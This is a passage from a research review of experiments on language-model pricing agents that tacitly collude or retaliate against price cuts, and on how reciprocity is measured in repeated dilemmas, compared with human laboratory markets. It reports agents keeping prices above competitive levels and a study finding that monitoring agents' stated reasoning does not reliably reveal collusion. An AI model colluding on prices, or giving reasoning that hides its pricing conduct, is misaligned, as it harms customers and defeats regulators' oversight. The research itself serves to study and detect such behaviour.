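Asking language-model pricing agents directly doesn't reveal whether they collude, which makes their pricing harder to regulate. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, it said it wouldn't.

The notes agents write while pricing are more informative but still unreliable. In Tran and Yu's test, GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses, and it did retaliate. The open-weight models mentioned them in up to 16 percent of responses and never retaliated. When Qwen3-8B agents in the trading market could message each other every period, about 80 percent of the messages proposed acting together. None contained a threat, and no agent punished a rival that stopped cooperating.

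Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, studied the question more systematically with nine models in markets of two and three sellers. In the two-seller markets, they used a separate language model to extract the cause-and-effect claims in each agent's reasoning, for instance that it set its price in response to its rival's. They then tested statistically which of these relationships appeared in the agent's prices, sales and profits. They use the overlap between the claims and the test results to measure what they call structural faithfulness. Their second measure, intent faithfulness, compares how competitive or cooperative an agent's reasoning sounds with how its prices move.

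How high a model kept its prices was largely unrelated to how faithful its stated reasoning was. The most collusive model accurately reported its cooperative intent but described the causes of its prices poorly. In the three-seller markets, GPT-5 had the highest structural faithfulness and still kept prices above the competitive level. Lee and Park conclude that monitoring an agent's reasoning can't be the only safeguard against collusion.

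That conclusion seems right, but the results are less discouraging than the paper's subtitle, which says that such monitoring "cannot detect collusion". A monitor looking for cooperative intent would have had good evidence against the most collusive model. Structural faithfulness also isn't the property a regulator needs most, because an agent that says it follows its rival's price, and does, is faithful whether it is competing normally or punishing. Lee and Park measure collusion by profits above the competitive level, so their results don't show whether any of the nine models would have punished a price cut.

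All these agents could affect each other only through prices or, at most, short messages. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude, so agents in real markets might coordinate more.

### Markets with different models

Most of these experiments pair an agent with a copy of itself, but competing firms may well buy their software from different suppliers. Lee, working separately from Lee and Park, put low-cost models from four companies into markets with four sellers, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 periods. The table gives the share of the monopolist's extra profit that the sellers captured, next to the average for the same models when each competed only with copies of itself.

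| Sellers | Mixed market | Average of the separate markets |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| Two DeepSeek, two GPT | −0.11 | 0.04 |

Mixing models didn't reliably lower profits. Adding Gemini tended to raise them, and Lee traces this to the first few periods. Gemini opened at exactly 3.00 in all 220 cases and Claude at exactly 2.50, both well above the monopoly price of 2.05. Prices then fell for about 30 periods before mostly leveling off, and they leveled off higher in markets with Gemini. In four of the 20 markets with only Gemini agents, prices never came down from 3.00. Each firm in those four markets earned less than half the competitive profit, while the agents described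 a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes. The individual effects of mixing are uncertain, because none remained significant on Lee's main test after correcting for the number of comparisons.

GPT agents made markets unstable. Prices settled in 102 of the 120 runs without them and in 11 of the 100 runs with them. Two GPT agents in a market of four were enough to keep the other two changing their prices.

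In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, Gemini kept prices higher but earned less. Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. Because of that six-cent difference, each DeepSeek firm earned more than each Gemini firm, by about a quarter of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. Economists call this pattern price leadership, in which one firm holds up the price and others sell more by charging slightly less. Fish and colleagues had seen the same thing when their P2 agent outearned the P1 agent. This pattern makes it harder to assign blame, since an authority that looked for the firm with the largest gain would find one that only followed.

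Lee also recorded how often an agent lowered its price in the period after a rival newly undercut it. The figures below pool all the markets each model took part in, except the last column, which covers markets with only that model.

| Model | Cut its price after an undercut, periods 2–30 | Same, periods 31–200 | Notes that mention "price war" | Profit share among copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 54% | 18% | 4% | 0.79 |
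| Gemini | 51% | 22% | 26% | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek | 63% | 31% | 53% | 0.24 |
| GPT | 23% | 30% | 4% | −0.15 |

Once prices had settled, the models with the highest profits retaliated the least, the opposite of what one would expect if punishment were holding prices up. DeepSeek wrote about price wars far more than the others and responded to undercutting most often, yet it ended up near the competitive price in half of its own markets. Its agents described even those prices as tacit collusion. By answering cuts with cuts, DeepSeek seems to have brought prices down in the opening phase, when its agents had no stable price to defend.

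A seller could have profited by undercutting the prices that Claude and Gemini held. Cutting its price to 1.50 while its three rivals stayed at the monopoly price would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per period, and by Lee's figures only about one undercut in five drew a response in the next period. DeepSeek undercut by only a few cents and did not take the rest of the available profit. As with the learning algorithms that ignore their rivals, the price may have lasted because no seller tried a large enough cut.

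Lee's undercuts aren't forced cuts, though, and many were tiny. An undercut could be as small as one cent. In the period after a rival undercut it, Claude was within two cents of the rival's price 59 percent of the time but had lowered its own price only 18 percent of the time, so it must often have been that close already. One pair of enforcing Llama agents in Tran and Yu's experiments ignored cuts of 2 percent and punished cuts of 5 percent or more, so an agent can ignore a one-cent difference and still answer a 10 percent cut.

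## Measuring reciprocity in AI agents

Researchers have forced price cuts on only a few language-model pricing agents, but they have recorded many agents' responses to defection in repeated dilemmas. They usually summarize these responses in a reciprocity score. There are several such scores, and an agent can look highly reciprocal on one and not at all on another.

### Four conditional cooperation rates

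Most measures start from how often an agent cooperates after each possible outcome of the previous round. Write $p_{CD}$ for its cooperation rate after it cooperated and its partner defected, with the agent's own move always first. Suppose an agent has these rates:

$$p_{CC}=0.9,\quad p_{CD}=0.5,\quad p_{DC}=0.4,\quad p_{DD}=0.1$$

Reciprocity is the effect of the partner's last move, averaged over the agent's own last move:

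$$\frac{(p_{CC}+p_{DC})-(p_{CD}+p_{DD})}{2}=\frac{1.3-0.6}{2}=0.35$$

Persistence is the effect of the agent's own last move, averaged over the partner's:

$$\frac{(p_{CC}+p_{CD})-(p_{DC}+p_{DD})}{2}=\frac{1.4-0.5}{2}=0.45$$

So this agent reciprocates, but it is even more inclined to repeat its own last move. A reactive strategy ignores its own last move, so its persistence is 0 and its reciprocity is $p-q$. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) split behaviour into reciprocity, persistence and a third component, matching. Matching measures how much more an agent cooperates after both players made the same move, and for this agent it is 0.05.

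Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, use a simpler measure, the drop in an agent's cooperation after it is exploited. This is $p_{CC}-p_{CD}$, or 0.40 for the agent above, and it always equals reciprocity plus matching. The table applies all four measures to some fixed strategies.

| Strategy | Cooperates after | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | CC, DC | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
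| Grim trigger | CC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | CC, DD | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeat own last move | CC, CD | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | Everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Win-stay, lose-shift has a reciprocity of 0 even though it retaliates when exploited. Its partner's cooperation makes it cooperate if it cooperated last time but defect if it defected last time, and these two effects cancel out. An agent with a reciprocity of 0 may therefore still punish defection. The drop does detect this punishment, but it doesn't distinguish win-stay, lose-shift from tit-for-tat or the grim trigger.

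### Mistaking persistence for reciprocity

Researchers often measure reciprocity as $p_{CD}-p_{DC}$, which compares the two outcomes in which the players made different moves. Han and colleagues point out that this difference always equals persistence minus reciprocity, so it can be positive even for an agent that reciprocates. The example agent scores 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.10, which looks anti-reciprocal because tit-for-tat scores −1. But the agent's reciprocity is 0.35, and its score is positive only because its persistence, the tendency to repeat its own moves, is higher, at 0.45.

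Pooling all the rounds can produce the opposite error, showing reciprocity where there is none. Suppose an agent ignores its partner and repeats its own last move 90 percent of the time, so its reciprocity is 0. Suppose also that in 80 percent of rounds it and its partner had just made the same move, cooperating half the time and defecting half the time. The agent will then cooperate in 74 percent of rounds that follow its partner's cooperation and 26 percent of those that follow a defection. Subtracting the second rate from the first would give a reciprocity of 0.48. Copies of one model with the same prompt could easily produce such a record, because they are likely to open with the same move. Giving the four conditional rates equal weight avoids the problem.

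### Scripted opponents

Experimenters can also control what the partner does. Jung and colleagues had five open-weight models play 30-round games against four programs whose probability of cooperating is set by the last round's outcome. Two are generous and help sustain mutual cooperation, while the other two are extortionate and exploit a partner who cooperates. The score is the agent's cooperation rate with the generous programs minus its rate with the extortionate ones, so an agent that always cooperates or always defects scores 0.

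This gap builds up over many rounds, so persistence can increase it. The example agent would eventually cooperate 80 percent of the time with a partner that always cooperates, and 17 percent of the time with one that always defects. The gap of 0.63 is almost twice the agent's reciprocity of 0.35. When matching is 0, the gap equals reciprocity divided by one minus persistence. The total price response in Fish and colleagues' regression has the same form, with the stickiness of prices in place of persistence.

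Win-stay, lose-shift also produces a gap without reciprocity. If it opens by cooperating, it always cooperates with a constant cooperator and cooperates half the time with a constant defector, which gives a gap of 0.5.

Jung and colleagues found that models trained mainly to follow instructions often kept cooperating with partners that exploited them. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tended to pursue short-term gains and undermine cooperation. Both tendencies can produce a small gap between the two cooperation rates, so studies need to report both rates alongside the score.

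### Estimating which strategies agents use

Strategy frequency estimation uses the whole record of play to estimate what share of players follow each of several known strategies. Dal Bó and Fréchette developed it in 2011 for experiments with people. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, applied it to Q-learning agents. The method has four steps:

1. List the candidate strategies, such as always defect, tit-for-tat and the grim trigger.
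2. Assume that each player follows one of them for the whole game, making the prescribed move with probability σ and the other move by mistake.
3. For each player and strategy, calculate how likely the observed moves are. If $m$ moves fit the strategy and $n$ don't, this is $\sigma^m(1-\sigma)^n$.
4. Find the mix of strategies and the value of σ that make all the players' moves together most likely.

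If nine of a player's ten moves fit tit-for-tat and six fit always defect, then at σ = 0.9 those moves are 729 times as likely under tit-for-tat as under always defect. The player therefore counts almost entirely toward the estimated share of tit-for-tat.

The method can't separate strategies that behave identically in the data. Always cooperating and tit-for-tat produce the same moves until somebody defects, and trained Q-learning agents make no mistakes once learning stops. Kasberger and colleagues therefore forced one agent in each pair to depart from its strategy in three rounds and analysed only the other agent's moves. For agents with a memory of one round, they could check the estimates against the agents' lookup tables, and they found few differences, all minor.

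An agent whose strategy isn't on the list still gets a label, and the moves that don't fit that label are counted as mistakes. Han and colleagues had the same problem when they used a different method to match language models' ten-round games to four standard strategies. In 95 percent of the games they labelled tit-for-tat, no strategy on their list fitted exactly, so a trained classifier picked the closest one. They describe the labels as resemblances and don't claim the models were playing those strategies.

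The measures also differ in how much they reveal about detection, retaliation and forgiveness:

| Measure | Detection | Retaliation | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall cooperation rate | No | No | No |
| Gap between generous and extortionate partners | Partly: the agent must recognise a pattern | Mixed with forgiveness | Mixed with retaliation |
| Drop after being exploited | No | Yes, but only the first reply | No |
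| Reciprocity | No | Mixed with forgiveness | Mixed with retaliation |
| $p_{CD}$ and $p_{DD}$, reported separately | No | Yes, through a low $p_{CD}$ | Yes |
| Strategy frequencies | No | Yes, including its length | Yes, if the list has forgiving strategies |

Detection is almost absent because the experimenter shows the agent every move.

### Five language models

Han and colleagues had each of five models play 2,000 ten-round games against a copy of itself. In the prompt, they presented the game as a criminal interrogation, asked each agent to minimise its penalties, and told it either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish.

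| Model | Cooperation rate | Reciprocity | Persistence | $p_{CD}-p_{DC}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.5% | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Grok 4.20 | 71.3% | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 75.1% | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 60.6% | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 235B | 43.5% | −0.10 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Only Qwen was anti-reciprocal, although the last column would make all five models look that way. The cooperation rate is no better a measure of reciprocity, since Claude, the most reciprocal model, cooperated least.

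The persistence figures probably overstate how much the models respond to their own last move, because they combine games with different personas. Qwen cooperated 7 percent of the time when told it was cooperative and 80 percent when told it was selfish. If each Qwen agent had cooperated at random at its persona's rate, the combined persistence would still be about 0.54, because an agent that had just cooperated would probably be a "selfish" one and so likely to cooperate again. Much of Qwen's 0.75 could therefore come from the persona. This affects the reciprocity figures less, because each persona met both personas equally often.

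### Q-learning agents compared with people

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in the revised *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared Q-learning agents with people in twelve versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In every version, a player who defected against a cooperator got 50 and the cooperator got 12. Each player got 25 if both defected and, depending on the version, 32, 40 or 48 if both cooperated. The discount factor ranged from 0.5 to 0.95. For the people, it was the probability that the game would continue after each round.

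The researchers trained 1,000 pairs of agents for each version until neither agent's strategy changed for 100 million rounds, then measured cooperation over the next 1,000 rounds. They took most of the human data from earlier experiments and recruited 240 participants for the four versions with the highest rewards and discount factors. The table lists cooperation rates for people first, then for Q-learning agents.

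| δ | Reward 32 | Reward 40 | Reward 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8% / 0% | 21% / 0% | 45% / 3% |
| 0.75 | 19% / 0% | 60% / 0.4% | 68% / 31% |
| 0.90 | 36% / 9% | 80% / 39% | 89% / 66% |
| 0.95 | 52% / 38% | 83% / 55% | 88% / 60% |

People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The gap was largest at δ = 0.75 with a reward of 40. With that reward, the grim trigger could sustain cooperation at any δ above 0.40, yet the algorithms almost never cooperated in that version. People had an advantage that isn't reflected in the payoffs, because they had a lifetime of experience in reading others' intentions and the algorithms started with no experience.

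The comparison with people also depends on how much the algorithms experiment at random. With about fifty times as much experimentation, they cooperated slightly more than people at δ = 0.95 with a reward of 40 or 48. But at δ = 0.90 with a reward of 40, their cooperation fell from 39 to about 20 percent.

People and the Q-learning agents also cooperated in different ways. In the four versions with the new participants, variants of tit-for-tat and the grim trigger accounted for 83 to 95 percent of people's estimated strategies. The Q-learning agents more often learned win-stay, lose-shift or a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift, lose-shift, which cooperates only after both players defected. Two agents using win-shift, lose-shift alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate half the time, yet the strategy's reciprocity is −0.5. A partner could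 exploit it by always defecting, and would then earn 50 in every second round instead of the reward for mutual cooperation.

Kasberger and colleagues suggest that this strategy starts with two agents that always defect. As their estimates of the value of defecting fall, both may try cooperating after mutual defection at about the same time. Each then earns the reward for mutual cooperation and learns to repeat the move. This resembles the coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza found in agents without memory.

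The same learning program can also produce agents with positive or negative reciprocity, depending on whom they train with. When the researchers rematched agents within groups of ten after each game, win-shift, lose-shift disappeared and the grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. Cooperation also stayed below 10 percent except at δ = 0.95 with a reward of 40 or 48.

### Cooperation without reciprocity

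If people cooperate partly because they can reward and punish the same partner later, they should cooperate less with strangers. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) cites an experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues in which people cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent of the time when partners were shuffled.

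Gao and Raffo had five small open-weight language models play a similar 100-round game, and none showed a comparable fall in cooperation. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round with both kinds of partner. Gemma's cooperation rate fell only from 93 to 88 percent, and Falcon's was above 87 percent in both cases. Llama and Phi cooperated more when told that their partners would change, and Phi's rate rose from 28 to 50 percent.

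The comparison is rough because each model played only one run per condition, and the "shuffled" partner also had no memory, so the conditions differed in more than the matching. The models are also older than those that Han and colleagues tested. Still, the high cooperation rates in these runs don't seem to have depended on a chance to reciprocate.

Qwen's perfect record shows why a cooperation rate can't establish whether an agent reciprocates. Its partner never defected either, so the data contain no response to a defection, and $p_{CD}$ and $p_{DD}$ can't be calculated. An agent that would forgive any defection and one that would retaliate at once would have produced the same 100 rounds. Only a forced or scripted defection could distinguish them, just as Tran and Yu needed a forced price cut to distinguish deterred agents from enforcing ones.

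### How far the scores move

Multiplying every payoff in a dilemma by the same positive number shouldn't change how anyone plays. The grim-trigger threshold, for instance, is a ratio of payoff differences, so the multiplier cancels out. Han and colleagues tested this by multiplying their penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000, and all five models changed their behaviour:

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
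|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok has both the lowest and the highest cooperation rates of any model, so a ranking of the models by cooperation can depend on the units the experimenter happened to choose.

These changes don't show that reciprocity shifted by as much, because Grok's cooperation on the opening move, when there was nothing yet to reciprocate, varied by 76 percentage points across the ten scales.

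Wording also had large effects, which depended on the size of the penalties. When no penalty in the prompt exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more if told they were selfish than if told they were cooperative. With larger penalties, Claude and Gemini cooperated more if told they were cooperative, while Qwen and Grok still cooperated more if told they were selfish. The interrogation story may explain the unexpected results because it makes "cooperative" ambiguous, since a suspect can cooperate with a partner in crime or with the police.

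Sensitivity to scale also differed by language, but the Arabic and Chinese prompts told the models to maximise a reward while describing the payoffs as penalties. That inconsistency may explain some of the difference.

A prompt can also change reciprocity more directly. Jung and colleagues found that a short reminder to maximise the total payoff across all rounds made several reasoning models cooperate more conditionally. A low score on the original prompt therefore didn't mean these models couldn't reciprocate.

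A longer memory can raise or lower cooperation among Q-learning agents, depending on the game. With a reward of 48 and heavy exploration, Kasberger and colleagues found that extending memory from one round to two raised cooperation from 81 to nearly 100 percent at δ = 0.90, but lowered it from 27 to 3 percent at δ = 0.75.

Chance explains little of the variation in cooperation across payoff scales for Gemini, the only model that Han and colleagues retested. They repeated the test at four of Gemini's ten payoff scales, and the cooperation rates came within 4 percentage points of the originals. A score can therefore look dependable when the same test is repeated, even though stating the payoffs in different units would have changed it much more.

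## From dilemma experiments to market experiments with people

If people's reciprocity in a dilemma predicted how they set prices, that would be a human precedent for using reciprocity scores to judge the collusion risk of AI agents. Laboratory subjects have played repeated dilemmas and run imaginary firms for over half a century. Most of the evidence compares different groups in different games, but some follows the same people as conditions change.

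### Practice, patience and risk

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. Players saw each other's moves and kept the same partner for a whole game. After each round, the game continued with a fixed probability δ. When it ended, they started a new game, usually with someone else.

The table gives their estimates of how many people cooperate in the first round when the payoffs are equivalent to 4, 3, 1 and 0.

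| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners hardly responded to δ. With practice, people cooperated less when the game was likely to end soon and more when it was likely to continue. A test in which each person plays only one game would therefore miss most of the effect of patience.

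The grim-trigger condition explains only part of the pattern. By the seventh game, 49 percent of people opened with cooperation when a grim trigger could sustain it, compared with 14 percent when it couldn't. About half therefore still opened with defection in games where both players would have done better by cooperating. The condition assumes that the other player will cooperate too, and a player who is wrong about that gets the sucker payoff.

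Suppose a player thinks the other will use the grim trigger with probability $x$ and will otherwise always defect. Playing the grim trigger is then at least as good as always defecting if

$$x \;\ge\; \frac{P-S}{\dfrac{R-P}{1-\delta}-(T-P)+(P-S)}.$$

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player needs to be 69 percent confident that the other will reciprocate for cooperation to be worthwhile at δ = 0.55, 20 percent at δ = 0.75 and 3 percent at δ = 0.95. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high cooperation only where the required confidence was low. In two games with δ = 0.875, 86 percent of people cooperated when they needed about 5 percent confidence, and roughly a third did when they needed 35 percent.

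By this measure, people should find it easy to collude in the logit duopoly. If the sellers could choose only between the competitive and monopoly prices, a seller with δ = 0.95 would find it worthwhile to collude if it were just 5 percent confident that its rival would hold the monopoly price. But this calculation assumes the sellers already know the collusive price, which real sellers have to find for themselves.

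### The same people retaliate more in some games than in others

Dal Bó and Fréchette also asked people to specify their whole strategy, in an experiment published in 2019. The payoffs were the ones that Kasberger and colleagues later used to compare people with Q-learning agents, with a reward of 32 or 48 for mutual cooperation. These are the shares choosing the three most common strategies, as their survey reports them:

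| Reward | δ | Always defect | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 53% | 6% | 5% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 47% | 10% | 10% |
| 32 | 0.90 | 14% | 17% | 39% |
| 32 | 0.95 | 22% | 6% | 25% |
| 48 | 0.50 | 25% | 36% | 19% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 12% | 35% | 30% |

With the lower reward, the share choosing the grim trigger or tit-for-tat rose from 11 percent at δ = 0.5 to 56 percent at δ = 0.9. An experimenter could therefore get a low or a high average reciprocity score just by choosing δ. (The drop at 0.95 may be partly an artefact, since the three strategies cover only about half of the people there.)

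An experiment by Matsushima and Toyama (2011) comes closer to following individuals. Each participant played six repeated dilemmas with δ = 0.967, seeing only a signal of what the partner had done. The signal was right 90 percent of the time in three of the games and 60 percent in the other three. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette, people were 51 percentage points more likely to cooperate after a good signal than after a bad one when signals were 90 percent accurate, and 17 points more likely when they were 60 percent accurate.

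Reciprocity towards the partner's actual moves fell even more, from about 0.41 to 0.03. These figures take into account that a 90 percent accurate signal preserves 80 percent of the difference between cooperation and defection, while a 60 percent accurate signal preserves only 20 percent. An experimenter who had tested these people only in the clear games would have badly overestimated how strongly they would reciprocate when they could barely see their partner's moves, as when a seller's rivals offer secret discounts.

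Uncertainty doesn't always reduce cooperation this much. In an experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues (2015), 61 percent of people opened with cooperation when each player saw only their own signal and 10 percent of signals were wrong, compared with 65 percent when everyone saw the true moves. The people with private signals also tolerated more apparent defections before retaliating.

### Why people reciprocate

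A score would be more likely to carry over if it measured a stable taste for repaying others. In *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games*, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand compared how people played a noisy repeated dilemma with how much money they gave away in a dictator game, where one person decides how to split a sum with another. Giving predicted cooperation when cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium. When it could be, generous people cooperated no more than others, and most players said their main aim was to earn the most points in the long run.

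In Reuben and Suetens (2012), players chose one move in case the current round was the last and another in case it wasn't. People cooperated more when the game might continue, and few of those who knew that the other player had cooperated did so in return in a last round. This is close to the test suggested earlier for telling a strategic reciprocator from one who likes to reciprocate, and most people were strategic by this measure.

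Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust link between cooperation and risk aversion, gender, economics training or patience either. But people who cooperated in the first round of their first game were more likely to open later games with cooperation. So individuals differ in a lasting way within one kind of game, but the usual measures of personality and preference don't capture the difference. It may have more to do with how people handle uncertainty about their partner.

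If reciprocity is mostly strategic, people in a market should retaliate when it is profitable. An experiment by Rojas (2012) fits this prediction. In each round, sellers knew whether demand was low, medium or high before they chose a low or a high output. When demand is high, a seller gains more from cheating now, while the future loss stays about the same. The sellers colluded less in those rounds and more again when demand fell.

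### Two sellers and four sellers

The classic market experiments use Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the total determines the price. Producing less is the cooperative move. In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) ran markets with two to five firms under the same rules. Two firms colluded to some extent, while three tended to produce the competitive (Nash) output. Groups of four or five never colluded, and typically produced that amount or more.

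Most later studies found similar results. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (2021) cites a replication by Roux and Thöni and an experiment by Fonseca and colleagues. In the Fonseca experiment, collusion rose as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. Waichman and colleagues found more collusion with two firms than with three, although the difference among managers was too small to be reliable.

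More time doesn't seem to help four sellers collude either. An earlier experiment had found that markets that were very competitive for the first 25 to 50 periods slowly became collusive over 1,200 periods. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth confirmed this for pairs of firms. With four firms, no market became permanently collusive, and average output stayed above the Nash level throughout.

The incentive condition changes too little to explain a drop this sharp by itself. With linear demand and constant costs, $n$ Cournot firms using the grim trigger can sustain the monopoly output if

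$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{(n+1)^2}{(n+1)^2+4n},$$

which is 0.53 for two firms, 0.57 for three and 0.61 for four. Uncertainty about the others grows much faster. If each rival independently has a 70 percent chance of being willing to hold back output, the chance that all of them will is 70 percent with one rival and 34 percent with three.

Retaliation also becomes harder to aim at one rival when a market has more than two sellers. In a dilemma experiment by Camera and Casari (2009), people in groups of four were paired anew each round and could see who had done what. In the second round, people who met the same partner again cooperated 96 percent of the time if that partner had cooperated and 40 percent if the partner had defected. Those who met a different partner cooperated 89 percent of the time if that partner had cooperated with someone else and 62 percent if the partner had defected. They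 could single out a defector because they played in pairs. A seller who floods the market to punish one rival hurts all the others too, and the innocent ones may mistake the punishment for a new defection.

Adding sellers usually changes both the incentives and the uncertainty. Martinez Martinez and Normann designed a repeated dilemma to separate the two, adding players while holding the minimum discount factor constant. The 2021 Cournot study concludes that the number of firms doesn't matter by itself, and suggests that the incentive to collude or the obviousness of the collusive choice does.

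A reciprocity score from a two-player dilemma doesn't measure any of this. But the experiments with people shouldn't reassure anyone about AI sellers. In Lee's markets, four copies of Claude captured 79 percent of the extra profit a monopolist would make, while four people would probably have captured none.

Experimenters have varied many conditions besides the number of sellers. In *How Much Collusion?*, Engel (2007) put results from more than 100 papers, covering some 500 settings, on a common scale. One version of his index runs from the Walrasian outcome, where price equals marginal cost, to the outcome that is best for the firms. Its baseline is lower than that of the price index used here, so two logit firms charging the competitive price of 1.47 would score 0.51 on Engel's index without colluding. In *Tacit Collusion* (2015), Engel complains that competition authorities neglect these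 experiments, even though the authorities have to judge whether a merger will make tacit collusion more likely.

Some changes have similar effects in dilemma and market experiments. When people could see what each of the others had earned, they contributed less across 71 studies of public-goods games, which are dilemmas for larger groups, and colluded less across 18 oligopoly studies. Seeing that a defector earns the most may tempt other players to defect too.

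### The Community Game and the Wall Street Game

A market differs from an abstract dilemma in its description as well as its rules. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) changed only the description. American students and, in a second experiment, Israeli pilots played a dilemma called either the Wall Street Game or the Community Game. People who knew the players had nominated likely cooperators and likely defectors. These nominations didn't predict who cooperated, and the name had a far larger effect than the nominators expected.

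Cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher in the Community Game, according to *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023). That figure comes from 48 people playing seven rounds with the same partner, and later experiments mostly found smaller effects. Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) found a difference of 18.5 points among 448 people, and Columbus and colleagues (2020) found 10.7 among 204. De Haan and Van Veldhuizen (2015) found the reverse among 52 people, with cooperation 8.9 points lower in the Community Game than in a "Banker" game. Weighted by number of participants, the four results average about 16 points. Experiments that compared a label with no label mostly found no reliable effect.

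A name could make people want to cooperate, or it could change what they expect the other player to do. To tell these apart, Ellingsen and colleagues also had the players move one after the other. The second mover already knows what the first has done, so the name could affect their choice only by changing their desire to cooperate. The name's effect disappeared in this version. In a dissertation that includes the experiment, Mollerstrom reports that the effect also disappeared when only one of the two players controlled their own move. Both results favour the explanation that the name changes expectations, though the argument is clearer for second movers than for first movers, who still have to guess how the other will reply.

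Beliefs could also explain why the effect sometimes reverses. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), groups contributed more under the Wall Street name in a repeated game where some members moved first. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for players' expectations of each other.

If labels work through beliefs, they should matter most when a player's confidence that the other will cooperate is near the minimum that makes cooperation worthwhile. In the 5-3-1-0 dilemma, that minimum is only 3 percent at δ = 0.95, so making players more pessimistic would change little. At δ = 0.6 it is 50 percent, and the same drop in confidence could lead many people to defect.

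### What changed and what didn't

The 2023 framing study separated the level of cooperation from reciprocity. In Zurich, 188 people played public-goods games in groups of four under the name Community Game, Wall Street Game, Environment Game or just Game. Each player received 20 points per round and could put any number into a shared pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group.

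In one part, the players stated how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. This schedule measures reciprocity directly, because players don't have to guess what the others will contribute. The game's name didn't affect the schedules. But when people played ten rounds in changing groups, they contributed more under the Community name than under the Wall Street name. Groups with similar schedules can end up contributing different amounts if they start with different expectations, because each person reacts to what the others do.

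Each person saw only one name, so the result is only about averages. There is also some reason to doubt that individual differences carry over. A separate test of how much people cared about others' payoffs predicted contributions best under the Community name and poorly under the Wall Street name, as if people had set those preferences aside. Neither finding is very secure, because fewer than 50 people saw each name.

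Renaming a game is also only a mild way to frame it as a market, because the players still contributed to a pot or chose between two moves, whereas a seller thinks about prices, customers and profit. A direct test would measure people's reciprocity in a neutral dilemma and then have the same people set prices against each other. Brandts and Riedl (2016), in *Market Interaction and Efficient Cooperation*, used the opposite order, giving people different kinds of market experience before a social dilemma. That design can show whether market experience changes how people cooperate, but not whether people who cooperate in a dilemma tend to collude as sellers.

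### Customers who aren't in the room

Cooperation between sellers hurts their customers, so a person with a conscience might choose not to cooperate. In the logit duopoly, the customers' loss from monopoly pricing is more than three times each seller's gain, so a seller who weighted that loss just 30 percent as heavily as its own profit would prefer the competitive price.

The dictator-game result suggests that such feelings may have little effect once cooperation serves the players' own interests. This inference is weak, because people may be more reluctant to harm a bystander than they are eager to give money to a stranger. Laboratory markets often can't test this, since a demand formula usually replaces the buyers. Collusion then harms no real customers, so these experiments could overstate how readily a seller who cares about customers would collude in a real shop.

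### What to expect of a score from another frame

When two people sell in a market where each can see the other's price, high reciprocity scores are a reasonable sign that they would respond to a price cut once they had some practice. The scores are a weaker guide to whether they would reach a high price, because that depends on what each expects of the other at the start, and even pairs in Cournot markets can take hundreds of periods to reach one. With four human sellers, the safest prediction is a competitive price, whatever their scores.

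Rankings of individuals are probably the results least likely to carry over from dilemmas to markets. People who knew the players couldn't pick out the cooperators in the Wall Street and Community games, and in Matsushima and Toyama's experiment the same participants reciprocated strongly when signals were accurate but barely responded to each other when they weren't. An experimenter who wants to know how someone will price would learn more from a few rounds of pricing that include a forced price cut than from a long series of dilemmas.

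## Whether a language model's reciprocity carries over from dilemmas to pricing

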